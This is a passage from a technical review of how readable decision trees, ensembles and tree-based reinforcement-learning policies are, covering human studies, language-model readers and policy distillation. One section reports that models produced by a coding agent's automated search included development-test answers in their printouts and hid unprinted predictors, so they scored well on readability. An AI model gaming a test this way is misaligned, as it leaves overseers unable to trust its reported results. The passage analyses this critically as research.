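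We can use the results for single trees to estimate how long a person would take to simulate a forest. At 17.8 seconds per tree, the average for classifying an animal, a forest of 100 trees would take half an hour and one of 500 about two and a half hours. These estimates are too low for most forests, because their trees usually have far more than 11 leaves.

Accuracy might suffer less than expected, because a mistake in one tree changes only one vote. Suppose a reader gets each of 101 trees right 77% of the time, as Slack and colleagues' participants did with single trees, and the mistakes are independent. If the true vote is 81 to 20, the reader will almost always find the right winner. If it is 56 to 45, the reader will be wrong about a quarter of the time. An experiment that gave people unlimited time and measured only whether they predicted correctly could therefore make a forest look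 quite readable. The readers would still have little idea what would happen if the input changed, since a small change can alter the paths in dozens of trees at once.

### Preference, trust and catching mistakes

People's opinions of a model sometimes match how well they perform with it. Piltaver and colleagues found a high correlation between how difficult participants rated a question and how long they took to answer it. Both measures concern effort, though, and someone who finds a model pleasant or convincing may still misread it.

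Participants in the VisRuler study gave the tool an average questionnaire rating of 6.24 out of 7. The lowest score, 5.87, was for the part about confidence. These ratings show that people liked the tool, but not that it improved their understanding of the ensembles.

People's preferences may also depend on what they want from an explanation. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, interviewed 32 people without technical training and asked them to select and sort cards that showed twelve forms of explanation. The forms included decision trees, single rules, similar past cases and the importance of each feature, and the cards covered decisions about health, safety, finance and education. They found that each form had strengths and weaknesses and suited different purposes. In their example, someone selling a house may want to know how to raise its value, while an estate agent wants to know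 why the model disagrees with her valuation. The cards were mock-ups, so the study shows which explanations people would like to see but not whether they could use them correctly.

Trust is harder to interpret, because more trust is an improvement only if the model is accurate enough to warrant it. In the experiment described earlier, participants sided with a neural-backed tree on blurred images much more often than its accuracy justified. A good experiment therefore has to include cases where the model is wrong and check whether people notice.

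In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which first appeared in 2017, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the result. Slack and colleagues report that people were best at simulating the models whose calculations they could see. But in the version published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found that participants who saw the calculations were less able to detect and correct the model's large mistakes. They suggest that the extra information overloaded people, who then failed to notice that an apartment was unusual.

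The experiment used a linear model, and a tree might have a different effect because it presents fewer numbers at once. Even so, the experiment distinguishes the ability to follow a model from the ability to notice its mistakes. A loan officer who can trace every applicant through a tree may still fail to notice when it treats one of them absurdly. If a bank wants a readable model so that its staff will catch bad decisions, it should test them on some bad decisions and count how many they catch.

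## Tests with language models as readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers can test only a few small models this way. A language model can answer thousands of questions about many more models. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) used language models to score single trees, ensembles and other models on one scale, because they wanted to make models easier for AI agents that analyse data to read. The scores may not reflect how easily people can read the same models.

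### How the test works

The researchers generate artificial data from a known formula, fit a model to it, and print the model as text. A language model receives this text and a question, but cannot see the data or run the fitted model. An answer passes if it is close enough to the correct one, and the printed model's score is the share of answers that pass.

In one example, the formula is $3x_0 + 2x_1$ plus noise, and a third feature has no effect. A linear model fitted to these data prints as

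$$y = 2.98\,x_0 + 1.97\,x_1 + 0.03\,x_2 + 0.01$$

The question is what the model predicts when $x_0$ is 2 and the other two features are 0. The correct answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. The task is forward simulation, which people also performed in the experiments above.

There are 200 tests in six groups. Singh and colleagues used 43 of them while developing new models and held back the other 157, to check whether high scores carried over to new questions:

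| Group | Example of a question | Development | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which feature matters most? | 6 | 26 |
| Point simulation | What is the prediction for this input? | 17 | 26 |
| Sensitivity | How much does the prediction change if one feature rises by 1? | 6 | 26 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Which value of a feature would produce a given prediction? | 2 | 26 |
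| Structure | Can a reader compute the prediction in ten operations or fewer? | 2 | 26 |
| Complex functions | What is the prediction when the data contain thresholds or interactions? | 10 | 27 |

The paper describes the split as random, but most of the development tests involve point simulation, and only two require a counterfactual. A model can therefore score differently on the two sets simply because they contain different mixes of tests.

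For some questions, the correct answer comes from the original formula, not the fitted model. A small tree approximates a slope with a few steps, so a reader could follow the tree perfectly and still answer incorrectly because the tree fits the data badly. The score therefore depends on both how readable the model is and how well it fits.

### How trees and ensembles scored

The main reader was GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Singh and colleagues later repeated some of the tests with the much newer GPT-5.4:

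| Model | Read by GPT-4o | Read by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Single tree with eight leaves | 0.66 | higher than with GPT-4o |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.49 | about 0 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Random forest | plotted without a number | no number |
| TabPFN | 0.17 | about 0 |

The single tree uses hierarchical shrinkage, which pulls each leaf's prediction towards the averages higher up in the tree. TabPFN is one of the tabular foundation models discussed earlier.

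Not all of these scores are directly comparable. The GPT-4o scores come from the held-out tests, except for the boosted trees. According to the paper's text, both boosted-tree scores and the other GPT-5.4 scores, apart from linear regression, come from the development tests, though a caption labels them as held-out.

Small trees still score well above boosted trees, especially with the newer reader. With GPT-4o, linear regression scored slightly higher than the small tree, whereas participants in the study by Slack and colleagues did better with trees than with logistic regression. But a difference of 0.03 is only about five of the 157 questions, and many of the tests use linear formulas, which suit a linear model.

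The results for individual tests don't show how difficulty grows with size, because the two sets of tests point in opposite directions. In the development set, 90% of all models passed a simple prediction question, 46% passed one with eight features, and 24% passed one with twelve. In the held-out set, the pass rate was 29% for predictions with two to four features and 90% for those with seven to nine. The questions may have differed in other ways, such as how close an answer had to be to count as correct.

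### What the printout leaves out

A language model can use only what the text contains. The established models were printed as tree diagrams, tables of coefficients or rankings of feature importance. A ranking shows which feature matters most, but it isn't enough to calculate a prediction, and the paper doesn't specify which ensembles were printed only as rankings.

A reader with a full printout of the trees could calculate a prediction, though it would be a lot of work. A low score for an ensemble could mean that the reader failed to do the calculation or that the printout left out information needed for it.

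The comparison with GPT-5.4 suggests that missing information explains much of the problem. The boosted trees' score fell from 0.53 with GPT-4o to 0.15 with GPT-5.4, the stronger model. Singh and colleagues found that such drops often occurred because GPT-5.4 declined to answer when the text lacked the necessary information. GPT-4o sometimes guessed in such cases, and some of its guesses were right. Testing whether a strong language model can simulate an ensemble would require printing all the trees.

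The printout can also affect the scores of models of the same kind. People can read the curves of an explainable boosting machine as graphs, but as text the curves become long tables, and the model scored 0.49. SmartAdditive, one of the new models in the paper, also adds up one curve per feature but scored 0.73. It prints a single coefficient when a straight line fits a curve well, and a table of steps otherwise. The two models also learn their curves differently, so the printout may not explain the whole difference in scores.

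### Models designed to pass

SmartAdditive came from an automated search. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs programs, repeatedly rewrote the code that fits and prints a model. After each change, it checked the model's accuracy on 65 data sets and score on the development tests. Nine such searches produced 467 working models.

Singh and colleagues ranked these models and 16 established ones by prediction error, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. TabPFN, a foundation model, had an average rank of 0.16. HingeEBM, the most accurate of the ten new models that the paper highlights, had a rank of 0.19. Its readability score was 0.71, compared with 0.17 for TabPFN. HingeEBM seems to be almost as accurate as TabPFN and as easy to read as linear regression.

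But instead of the whole model, HingeEBM prints a linear equation under the heading "Ridge Regression", a standard kind of linear model. Its predictions come from a model whose slopes can change at certain values, and an explainable boosting machine that corrects the remaining errors if they contain enough of a pattern.

An example in the paper's appendix shows what this can do to a reader. The data follow $2x_0 + 0.5x_1$ plus an effect of $x_2$, which has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below. HingeEBM prints

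$$y = 1.9688\,x_0 + 0.5194\,x_1 + 1.5351\,x_2 - 0.1190$$

When $x_2 = -2$ and all other inputs are zero, the printed equation gives about −3.2. The true value is −0.6, and the full model should predict something close to that if it has learned the change of slope. A reader who evaluates the equation correctly will therefore get the model's prediction badly wrong.

When the test data are linear, the hidden part has little to correct, so the printed equation is nearly right. On real data, which often contain more complicated patterns, the hidden part can improve accuracy. The high readability score and the high accuracy may therefore come from different parts of the model.

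Like HingeEBM, TeacherStudentRuleSpline has a predictor that it doesn't print. It uses boosted trees to predict batches of cases and prints a formula trained to imitate them. Its readability score of 0.80 is the highest of the ten. Four of the five most accurate models on the list have an unprinted predictor. The other five models, whose descriptions mention no such predictor, have accuracy ranks between 0.48 and 0.62. One of them, a tree with four leaves, scored 0.71 for readability and ranked 0.59 for accuracy. The conflict between simplicity and accuracy that Breiman described is still visible when we set aside the models with unprinted predictors.

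The printed text of some new models included answers to the development tests, which is a more direct form of cheating. Singh and colleagues discovered this because those models did much worse on the held-out tests. Among the remaining models, scores on the two sets of tests had a correlation of 0.65. This figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because the researchers first removed the models whose two scores differed most.

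They also checked whether the results depended on the reader. Across 41 models, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.83 with GPT-5.4's and at 0.85 with Claude Haiku 4.5's. HingeEBM still scored 0.50 with GPT-5.4, far above the boosted trees. But when GPT-5.4 was the reader during a search, the best new models scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on the held-out tests, compared with 0.69 for linear regression, an improvement of about six questions at most.

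The new models were designed to help AI agents analyze data, and they did. Four agents answered research questions about 13 data sets, and GPT-4o graded their work against analyses by human experts. Access to ten of the new models raised the agents' average grades by 8% to 73%, and the weakest agent gained most. On mortgage data, HingeEBM's printed coefficients helped the agents notice a small effect of gender. Pointing the agents to existing packages of interpretable models made little difference. But the experiment compared whole packages, so it doesn't show that a model with a higher readability score is more useful.

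### Whether people would agree

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well their tests measure interpretability for humans. Other researchers have directly compared language models with human participants, but mostly on different kinds of explanation.

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues repeated an experiment on explanations of an app's predictions, such as whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. They replaced the participants with seven language models and reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the results varied between language models.

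Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, extended the comparison to 14 language models and five human studies. They measured how closely the language models' rankings of the explanations in each study matched people's rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The average correlation was 0.65. GPT-4o scored 0.62 and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.71.

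This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. A random ranking of three conditions has a correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct order half the time, since three of the six possible orders do. None of the five studies asked readers to work from a printed tree or ensemble.

Language models and people can also agree on which method is best on average and still disagree about a particular explanation. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) found a correlation of only 0.29 between automated and human judgements of whether individual written explanations helped a reader predict a model's output, although language models were much weaker then.

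A language model can also predict correctly without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as the profession a classifier would assign to a biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a reader who always named the true class would agree with it 50% of the time. On several data sets, language models that saw only the task and the names of the classes agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time. Adding explanations made little difference.

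Hiding the class names created another problem, because an "explanation" that only revealed them scored higher than every real explanation method of the same type. The names let the language model solve the original task again, although the explanation gave it no information about the classifier.

The tests by Singh and colleagues largely avoid the first problem, because their features have names like $x_0$ and the data are artificial. A language model given the loan tree described earlier might guess, without reading the tree, that an applicant with a high income will repay. But removing the names also removes the meaning that helped the physician in the diabetes study notice something odd.

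Kenny and colleagues give a condition under which a language model will rank two explanations, i and j, as people do, even if its scores are wrong. Let $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ be the average human scores, and let $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ be the amounts by which the language model's scores differ from them. The order is certain to stay the same if

$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

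In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, 77% of people ran the tree correctly and 64% ran the logistic regression correctly. Suppose a language model scores 95% on the tree and 90% on the regression. These scores are 18 and 26 points above the human ones, but they still put the tree first because the two errors differ by only 8 points, less than the human gap of 13. Another language model might be better at arithmetic and score 95% and 99%. Its errors differ by 17 points, which is enough to put the regression above the tree.

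Better language models therefore won't necessarily be better substitutes for people. If a language model could trace all 100 trees of a fully printed forest without a mistake, the forest would get the same score as a single small tree, although tracing the forest would be far more work for a person.

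## Decision trees as reinforcement learning policies

A policy's mistakes have longer consequences than a classifier's, because each action changes the state in which the policy must choose the next one. Misclassifying one loan applicant, by contrast, does not affect the next applicant. A good tree policy is therefore harder to obtain than a good tree classifier, and it becomes important to know whether the tree chooses the actions itself or only describes a neural network that does.

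### Reading, checking and repairing a policy

Researchers want trees as policies so that people can read and edit them and programs can prove how they behave. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a tree to play a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which the player moves a paddle along the bottom of a box to stop a bouncing ball from falling out. The tree has 31 nodes and tests the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. It played perfectly in test games.

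There are infinitely many starting positions, so test games can't cover them all. But the tree chooses the same action throughout each box of states, and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so linear inequalities can describe every possible game. Bastani and colleagues gave these inequalities to a solver, which searched for a starting position from which the ball would not come back up within 40 steps. If none exists, the same argument applies after every return, and the tree never loses.

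The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers found a clearly bad action in that part of the tree and added one test at the top that chooses a safer action in those states. A second check took under five seconds and found no more counterexamples. A similar repair would be difficult in a neural network because changing one weight usually affects the actions in many other states.

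Other proofs needed more simplification. For a tree that balances a pole on a moving cart, Bastani and colleagues proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of the physics.

For the full Atari version of Pong, the tree used positions and speeds extracted from the screen instead of pixels, since a readable policy also needs readable features.

### Behaviour cloning and compounding mistakes

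The usual methods for growing decision trees need labelled cases, such as past loan applicants for whom the correct answer is known. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the correct action for each state. The agent only receives rewards, often long after the action that earned them. Researchers therefore commonly use distillation, in which the actions of a trained network (the teacher) serve as labels for training the tree (the student).

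In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, a program runs the teacher, records each state with the action the teacher chose, and fits a tree to these pairs. The weakness is that the tree learns only about states the teacher reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that after one mistake a learner may face completely different states, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

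Suppose a policy earns one point for each of 200 steps that a pole stays up. The tree chooses the wrong action in 0.1% of the states it meets while following the teacher's course, and after any wrong action the pole falls. The tree then loses about 19 points per game on average, although it disagrees with the teacher in only one state in a thousand. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the general bound is

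$$J(\text{tree}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where J is the expected total cost, T is the number of steps and ε is the tree's error rate on the teacher's states. One factor of T is there because the tree has T opportunities to make a mistake, and the other because each mistake can spoil up to T steps. In the example the bound is 200² × 0.001 = 40 points. Doubling the length of the game would quadruple it.

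### DAgger

Ross and colleagues introduced an algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which also trains the student on states that its own mistakes lead to:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Let the tree act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and fit a new tree.
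5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the tree that performs best on a validation test.

Step 3 would be tedious for a human teacher, but a network can label thousands of states in moments.

DAgger's guarantee replaces $T^2\varepsilon$ with $uT\varepsilon$, apart from a constant. Here ε is the error rate on the states that the students visited during training, and u is the most points that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately. If the teacher can always recover with a loss of two points, the bound in the pole example is 2 × 200 × 0.001 = 0.4 points. But if a wrong action can make the pole fall at once, u can be as large as 200, and the bound is 40 points again.

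*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the teacher. In practice, though, DAgger often helps. Kohler and colleagues distilled networks into several kinds of simple policy and found that DAgger did better than behaviour cloning on both classic control tasks and simulated robots.

### Weighting the states that matter

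DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher as equally bad, so it may use up tests on states where the choice of action hardly matters. Bastani and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called VIPER, which uses the teacher's own estimates of how good each action is. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the teacher afterwards, and let V(s) be the expected return from following the teacher right away. VIPER gives each state the weight

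$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the loss from the worst possible action. In an invented example, 100 steps of the pole task remain, and the cart can push left or right:

| | Pole nearly upright | Pole about to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Expected points after the teacher's action | 100 | 100 |
| Expected points after the other action | 99 | 1 |
| Weight of the state | 1 | 99 |

When the pole is nearly upright, the teacher can correct a wrong push later, but when the pole is about to fall, a wrong push ends the game. Suppose the tree has room for one more test. One candidate would correct the tree's action in 50 nearly upright states, and another would correct it in a single state where the pole is about to fall. DAgger would favour the first test because it counts errors. VIPER would favour the second because it draws training examples in proportion to their weights, and the single state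 has a weight of 99, compared with a total of 50 for the nearly upright states.

On Atari Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, VIPER needed far smaller trees than DAgger:

| Score reached | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The last point made the VIPER tree six times as large. A program can still analyse the larger tree easily, and Bastani and colleagues wanted the tree for verification. For a given state, the program took under three seconds to find how far the state would have to change before the tree chose another action. A tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four such states and timed out after an hour on a fifth. Kohler and colleagues caution that such comparisons involve two very different pieces of software as well as two kinds of model.

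*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people still can't simulate VIPER's deep trees by hand. Human readers therefore gain less from them.

The advantage of weighting also seems to depend on the task. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* compared VIPER with a version of DAgger on trees small enough to read. At depth eight, VIPER scored 480 out of 500 on the pole task and DAgger scored 476. On a spacecraft-landing task, VIPER did slightly worse, scoring −169 to DAgger's −150. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees, though smaller than DAgger's, don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

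One reason may be that the weight measures only how bad the worst action is. If one of three actions is fatal and the other two are equally good, the state gets a high weight even if the tree only ever confuses the two good ones. The method also needs Q-values, which some teachers don't compute. For those teachers, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the teacher chooses each action, which is a less direct measure of how harmful a mistake would be.

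### Training the tree itself

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* introduces SYMPOL, a method that trains a tree without a teacher. It uses PPO, a standard algorithm that lets a policy act and then makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. A second model, the critic, estimates what outcome to expect in each state. The critic is needed only during training, so it can be an ordinary neural network.

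Training a hard tree avoids the conversion that soft trees need, but it makes learning unstable. Changing a test near the top of the tree can send many states down different paths, and the new actions then lead to new states. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training proceeds, up to 128 times the initial amount.

The paper compares SYMPOL with trees distilled from a network. Higher returns are better:

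| Task | Network | Distilled tree, depth 5 | Distilled tree, depth 8 | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | −72 | −97 | −75 | −80 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 95 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes after redundant paths were removed, compared with 60 and 292 for the distilled trees. On the pendulum and spacecraft tasks, distillation lost most of what the network had learned, and SYMPOL did much better with a smaller tree. The paper's claim that SYMPOL has no information loss is true by construction, because the tree is trained directly and then used as the policy. But SYMPOL can still perform far worse than a network, as it did on the spacecraft task.

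The paper also gives an example of a flaw that one can see by reading such a policy. An agent had to cross a small grid, avoid lava and reach a goal, which was always in the top right corner during training. SYMPOL solved the task every time. Its tree showed that the agent had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. When the researchers moved the lava and the goal, the agent got stuck. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree tested for the goal and solved the changed grids.

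Networks trained on the original grid failed in the same way, so using a tree didn't prevent the problem. But the tree let the researchers predict the failure before they tested for it. Anyone who thought to move the goal would have found the failure without reading the tree, though reading it suggests that test.

### Ensembles as policies

An ensemble can also serve as a policy. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) combines several trees with a gate that computes one weighted sum of the features for each tree. In the hard version, the tree with the largest sum alone determines the action, so a reader has to follow only one tree per decision. But finding that tree requires computing the sums, which takes 32 multiplications with eight trees and the four features of the pole task.

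In a small example, an agent on a square grid should go left if it is below the diagonal and right if it is above. A VIPER tree for this task grows from 9 nodes on a 5-by-5 grid to 21 on a 10-by-10 grid. The mixture needs only two single-leaf trees at every grid size, because the gate alone determines the direction. This makes it equivalent to an oblique tree with one test.

The same thing happened on the pole task. The best mixture again had two single-leaf trees and amounted to one rule, which pushes the cart right if

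$$2.18\,x + 7.22\,v + 20.64\,\theta + 25.33\,\omega > -1$$

where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. It earned the maximum reward, as did a VIPER tree of depth six.

More trees made the mixtures harder to verify. Proving that the pole stays up for ten steps took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight. The number of trees affected the time more than their depth did, which fits the theoretical results on ensembles. Vasic and colleagues suggest that people can easily simulate a small mixture, such as one with trees of depth ten or less and few features. They didn't test this, and even one full tree of depth ten is hard to grasp as a whole.

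Boosted trees have no single path for a reader to follow. Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, used them to control a simulated four-legged robot that walks, trots, paces and bounds. Plain DAgger produced unstable gaits, so they had the teacher take every action at the start of data collection and reduced its share to one in eight by the end. The boosted trees could then control the robot without the teacher, and for walking they earned over 10% more reward than the teacher did.

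To explain these policies, Acero and Li rank the features by importance. In the walking gait, the most important feature for the hip joints was the previous hip command, and for the thigh joints it was the previous thigh command. The robot receives 50 commands a second, so the ranking mainly shows that each movement continues the last one. It doesn't show when the policy would lift a leg or how it would react to a stumble.

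The ensemble's complexity may not have been necessary here. Acero and Li also distilled the teacher into explainable boosting machines, whose curves are easier to read. These matched the teacher's commands slightly better than the boosted trees did in all four gaits, and they also kept the robot moving. Short formulas did much worse, and the robot managed only a couple of strides with them.

### Acting and explaining

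Researchers may claim that a tree distilled from a network is a good policy to use instead of the network, or that it explains a network that remains in control. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) describes VIPER as a way of explaining an existing agent, whereas Bastani and colleagues put the tree in control and verified it.

When a tree trained to imitate a neural network chooses the actions itself, it should be judged by its return rather than its agreement with the network, and reading it shows how the system makes decisions. If the network still chooses the actions, the tree is useful only as far as it behaves like the network, regardless of its return.

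Vasic and colleagues measure this by fidelity, which they calculate over the steps of a game. For policies with continuous commands, such as the walking robot's, Acero and Li report R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The boosted trees scored between 0.95 and 0.99. Some of that may be easy to achieve, because each command resembles the previous one, which is among the features.

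As with copies of forests, high fidelity can hide the differences that matter. On the pole task, the VIPER tree had a fidelity of about 97%, so it differed from the network on about six steps of a 200-step game, yet both earned full marks. An example by Bastani and colleagues shows how misleading the measure can be. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, 32 steps from either end. A door one step before the left end leads to a reward of 99, and the right end gives 98.5. The teacher walks left and takes the door:

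| Policy | Agreement with the teacher | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 32 of 33 states (97%) | 0 |
| Always go right | 1 of 33 states (3%) | 98.5 |

The policy that always goes left misses the door, the only place where the choice matters. The other policy does almost the opposite of the teacher and earns nearly as much reward. A tree may therefore perform well but explain the teacher badly, or agree with the teacher almost everywhere but get the most important decision wrong.

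The simplified Pong game shows the same problem in practice. The solver found a counterexample for the tree, but the original network didn't fail on it, although the network might have had other faults that nobody could check for. Anyone who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly concluded that the network had the tree's fault. Because the two can behave differently, the proof that the repaired tree never loses doesn't guarantee that the network never loses.

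Fidelity also depends on the states one uses to measure it. If a network controls a robot, the tree should agree with the network in the states the network reaches, including rare emergencies. DAgger mostly trains the tree on states that the tree itself reaches, which helps the tree act well but may not make it the best description of the network.

### Pruning a policy

Distilled trees often have more leaves than they need. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves and then tried to shrink them. Before any pruning, the trees did about as well as their teachers on simple tasks but not on two of the simulated robots:

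| Task | Tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 488 | 500 |
| Driving a car up a hill | −102 | −101 |
| Landing a spacecraft (engines on or off) | 233 | 149 |
| Landing a spacecraft (continuous thrust) | 236 | 262 |
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | 1,815 | 3,917 |

Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on leaves hurt the trees' performance on the last two tasks. Bastani and colleagues had earlier trained a tree of 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014 on HalfCheetah, close to its teacher's 4,189. That tree had almost five times as many leaves, but its teacher was also much weaker and may have been easier to copy. On the first spacecraft task, the tree clearly outperformed its teacher, which is good for a policy but means the tree can't faithfully describe what the teacher does.

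Ringer and Tokic's own pruning method removes the parts of the tree that the policy rarely uses:

1. Run the policy and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes, and merge neighbouring leaves that choose the same action.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its reward.
4. Accept the change if the reward has not dropped too far, either since the previous step or below a fixed minimum. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

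Step 4 is necessary because a rarely visited node may prevent a crash. VIPER's weights address the same danger during training. Ringer and Tokic found that their method did better on most tasks than limiting the tree's depth or removing splits in nodes where nearly all cases had the same action. Their method also records each change and its effect on the reward, which a reviewer can inspect.

For the spacecraft with continuous thrust, some of the steps were:

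| Leaves | Average reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 | 96 |
| 654 | 219 | 126 |
| 126 | 164 | 150 |
| 120 | 155 | 146 |
| 32 | 206 | 91 |
| 31 | 168 | 157 |

The tree with 32 leaves kept most of the reward with about 3% of the leaves. But the average reward fell to around 150 near 120 leaves before it recovered, and removing one leaf from the 32-leaf tree lowered the reward by 38 points. If the spreads are standard deviations between landings, the 30-point gap between the largest tree and the 32-leaf one could easily be due to chance if each tree was tested on 25 landings, but probably not if each was tested on 100. Picking the best of many pruned trees also favours one that was lucky in its tests. Spreads this large mean that some landings go much worse than others, which matters more than the average if a crash is expensive.

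The result still suggests that SYMPOL's poor landings weren't due to the small size of its trees, which were about the same size. The comparison isn't exact, because SYMPOL's spacecraft could only switch its engines on or off, and because the distillation method Ringer and Tokic used can produce tests that combine several features.

They used leaf count as their only measure of interpretability and acknowledged Freitas's objection to it. Their procedure also accepts any change that keeps the reward high enough, even if the tree then matches its teacher's actions less often. The pruned trees are therefore candidates for replacing the networks, but using them to explain the networks would require measuring their fidelity again.

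## Measuring how interpretable a policy is

Counting leaves works for comparing two trees, but not for comparing a tree with a linear rule or a neural network, which have no leaves. To compare different kinds of policy, researchers have tried timing them on a computer, testing people on them, and having language models explain them.

### Timing a policy and weighing it

Kohler and colleagues measure simulatability in both of Lipton's senses without human participants. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out that action, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

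They applied both measures to policies distilled from trained networks. The tasks were eight classic control problems, such as balancing a pole, four simulated robots, and four Atari games in which the policy receives the positions of objects instead of pixels. The policies belonged to 15 classes:

- linear policies
- ordinary decision trees in five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes
- oblique trees in the same five sizes
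- neural networks in four sizes, from 2×2 to 16×16

This produced about 40,000 policies, but only around 400 were for Atari games, so the conclusions about those games are based on much less evidence.

### Why the policies had to be rewritten

A policy's run time depends partly on the software that runs it. A program normally calls a library function that hides the policy's calculations. One library may multiply whole arrays of numbers at once, while another performs the calculations one by one, so a difference in speed between two policies may come from the programming.

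Kohler and colleagues therefore translate every policy into a plain Python program that spells out each operation and performs them in sequence. They call this unfolding. One of their examples is a linear policy for driving a car up a hill. From the car's position p and velocity v, it computes a score for each action and picks the highest:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left:}\quad & 0.969\,p - 30.830\,v + 0.575\\
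\text{do nothing:}\quad & -0.205\,p + 22.592\,v - 0.630\\
\text{push right:}\quad & -0.763\,p + 8.237\,v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

A person can follow this policy with six multiplications, six additions or subtractions, and two comparisons. Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, a car rolling right at 0.01 gets the scores −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes right. If the car is rolling left at the same speed, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so the policy pushes left.

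The measures distinguished small policies from large ones only after unfolding. Before unfolding, policies of the same type got nearly the same values even if one had many times more parameters than another, so a tree with 128 nodes would be rated about as easy to read as a tree with four. A likely reason is that calling a library function takes a fixed amount of time, which hides the extra time that a few more steps take.

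The method needs more work for programs with loops. If the number of repetitions depends on the state, the length of the unfolded program varies from step to step, so the policy doesn't have a single size.

### Trees and networks on the two measures

Trees were more interpretable than networks when measured by time, but when measured by size, a network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The measures differ because a tree uses only one path for each action, while a network uses all of its parameters. The same reason applies to Lipton's comparison of deep trees and compact networks.

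To see how much reward is lost by using readable policies, Kohler and colleagues ran the best policy of each class on each task for 100 new episodes, or complete runs of the task. No class had the best trade-off between reward and interpretability on every task. A network had the best trade-off on the spacecraft-landing task, whichever measure they used, while a tree did on Pong.

None of the policies solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 state features and 18 actions. Some fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 features, and HalfCheetah, the running robot, which has 17. Kohler and colleagues take this as support for the view that interpretable policies are hard to find when the state has many features. But their trees were small and they trained few policies for each Atari game, so a readable policy for Seaquest may still exist.

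The researchers also partly decided what counts as solved. They lowered some of the thresholds for the robots, for example from 3,800 to 2,000 points for a hopping robot whose teacher scored only 2,200.

Kohler and colleagues also found that their more complex distilled policies did worse at Pong than simpler ones, and they suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise. They write that Pong requires a minimum level of interpretability, but this can't be true of policies in general. They set the threshold for each Atari game at the teacher's score or a human's, whichever was lower, so the teacher, a deep network, meets it by definition.

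They then trained a random forest to predict the two interpretability measures from properties of the task. The number of state features accounted for 81% of the total importance when predicting time and 36% when predicting size. This is partly because linear policies, oblique trees and networks all multiply the state features by weights, so more features mean more multiplications. With only 16 tasks, the exact percentages mean little.

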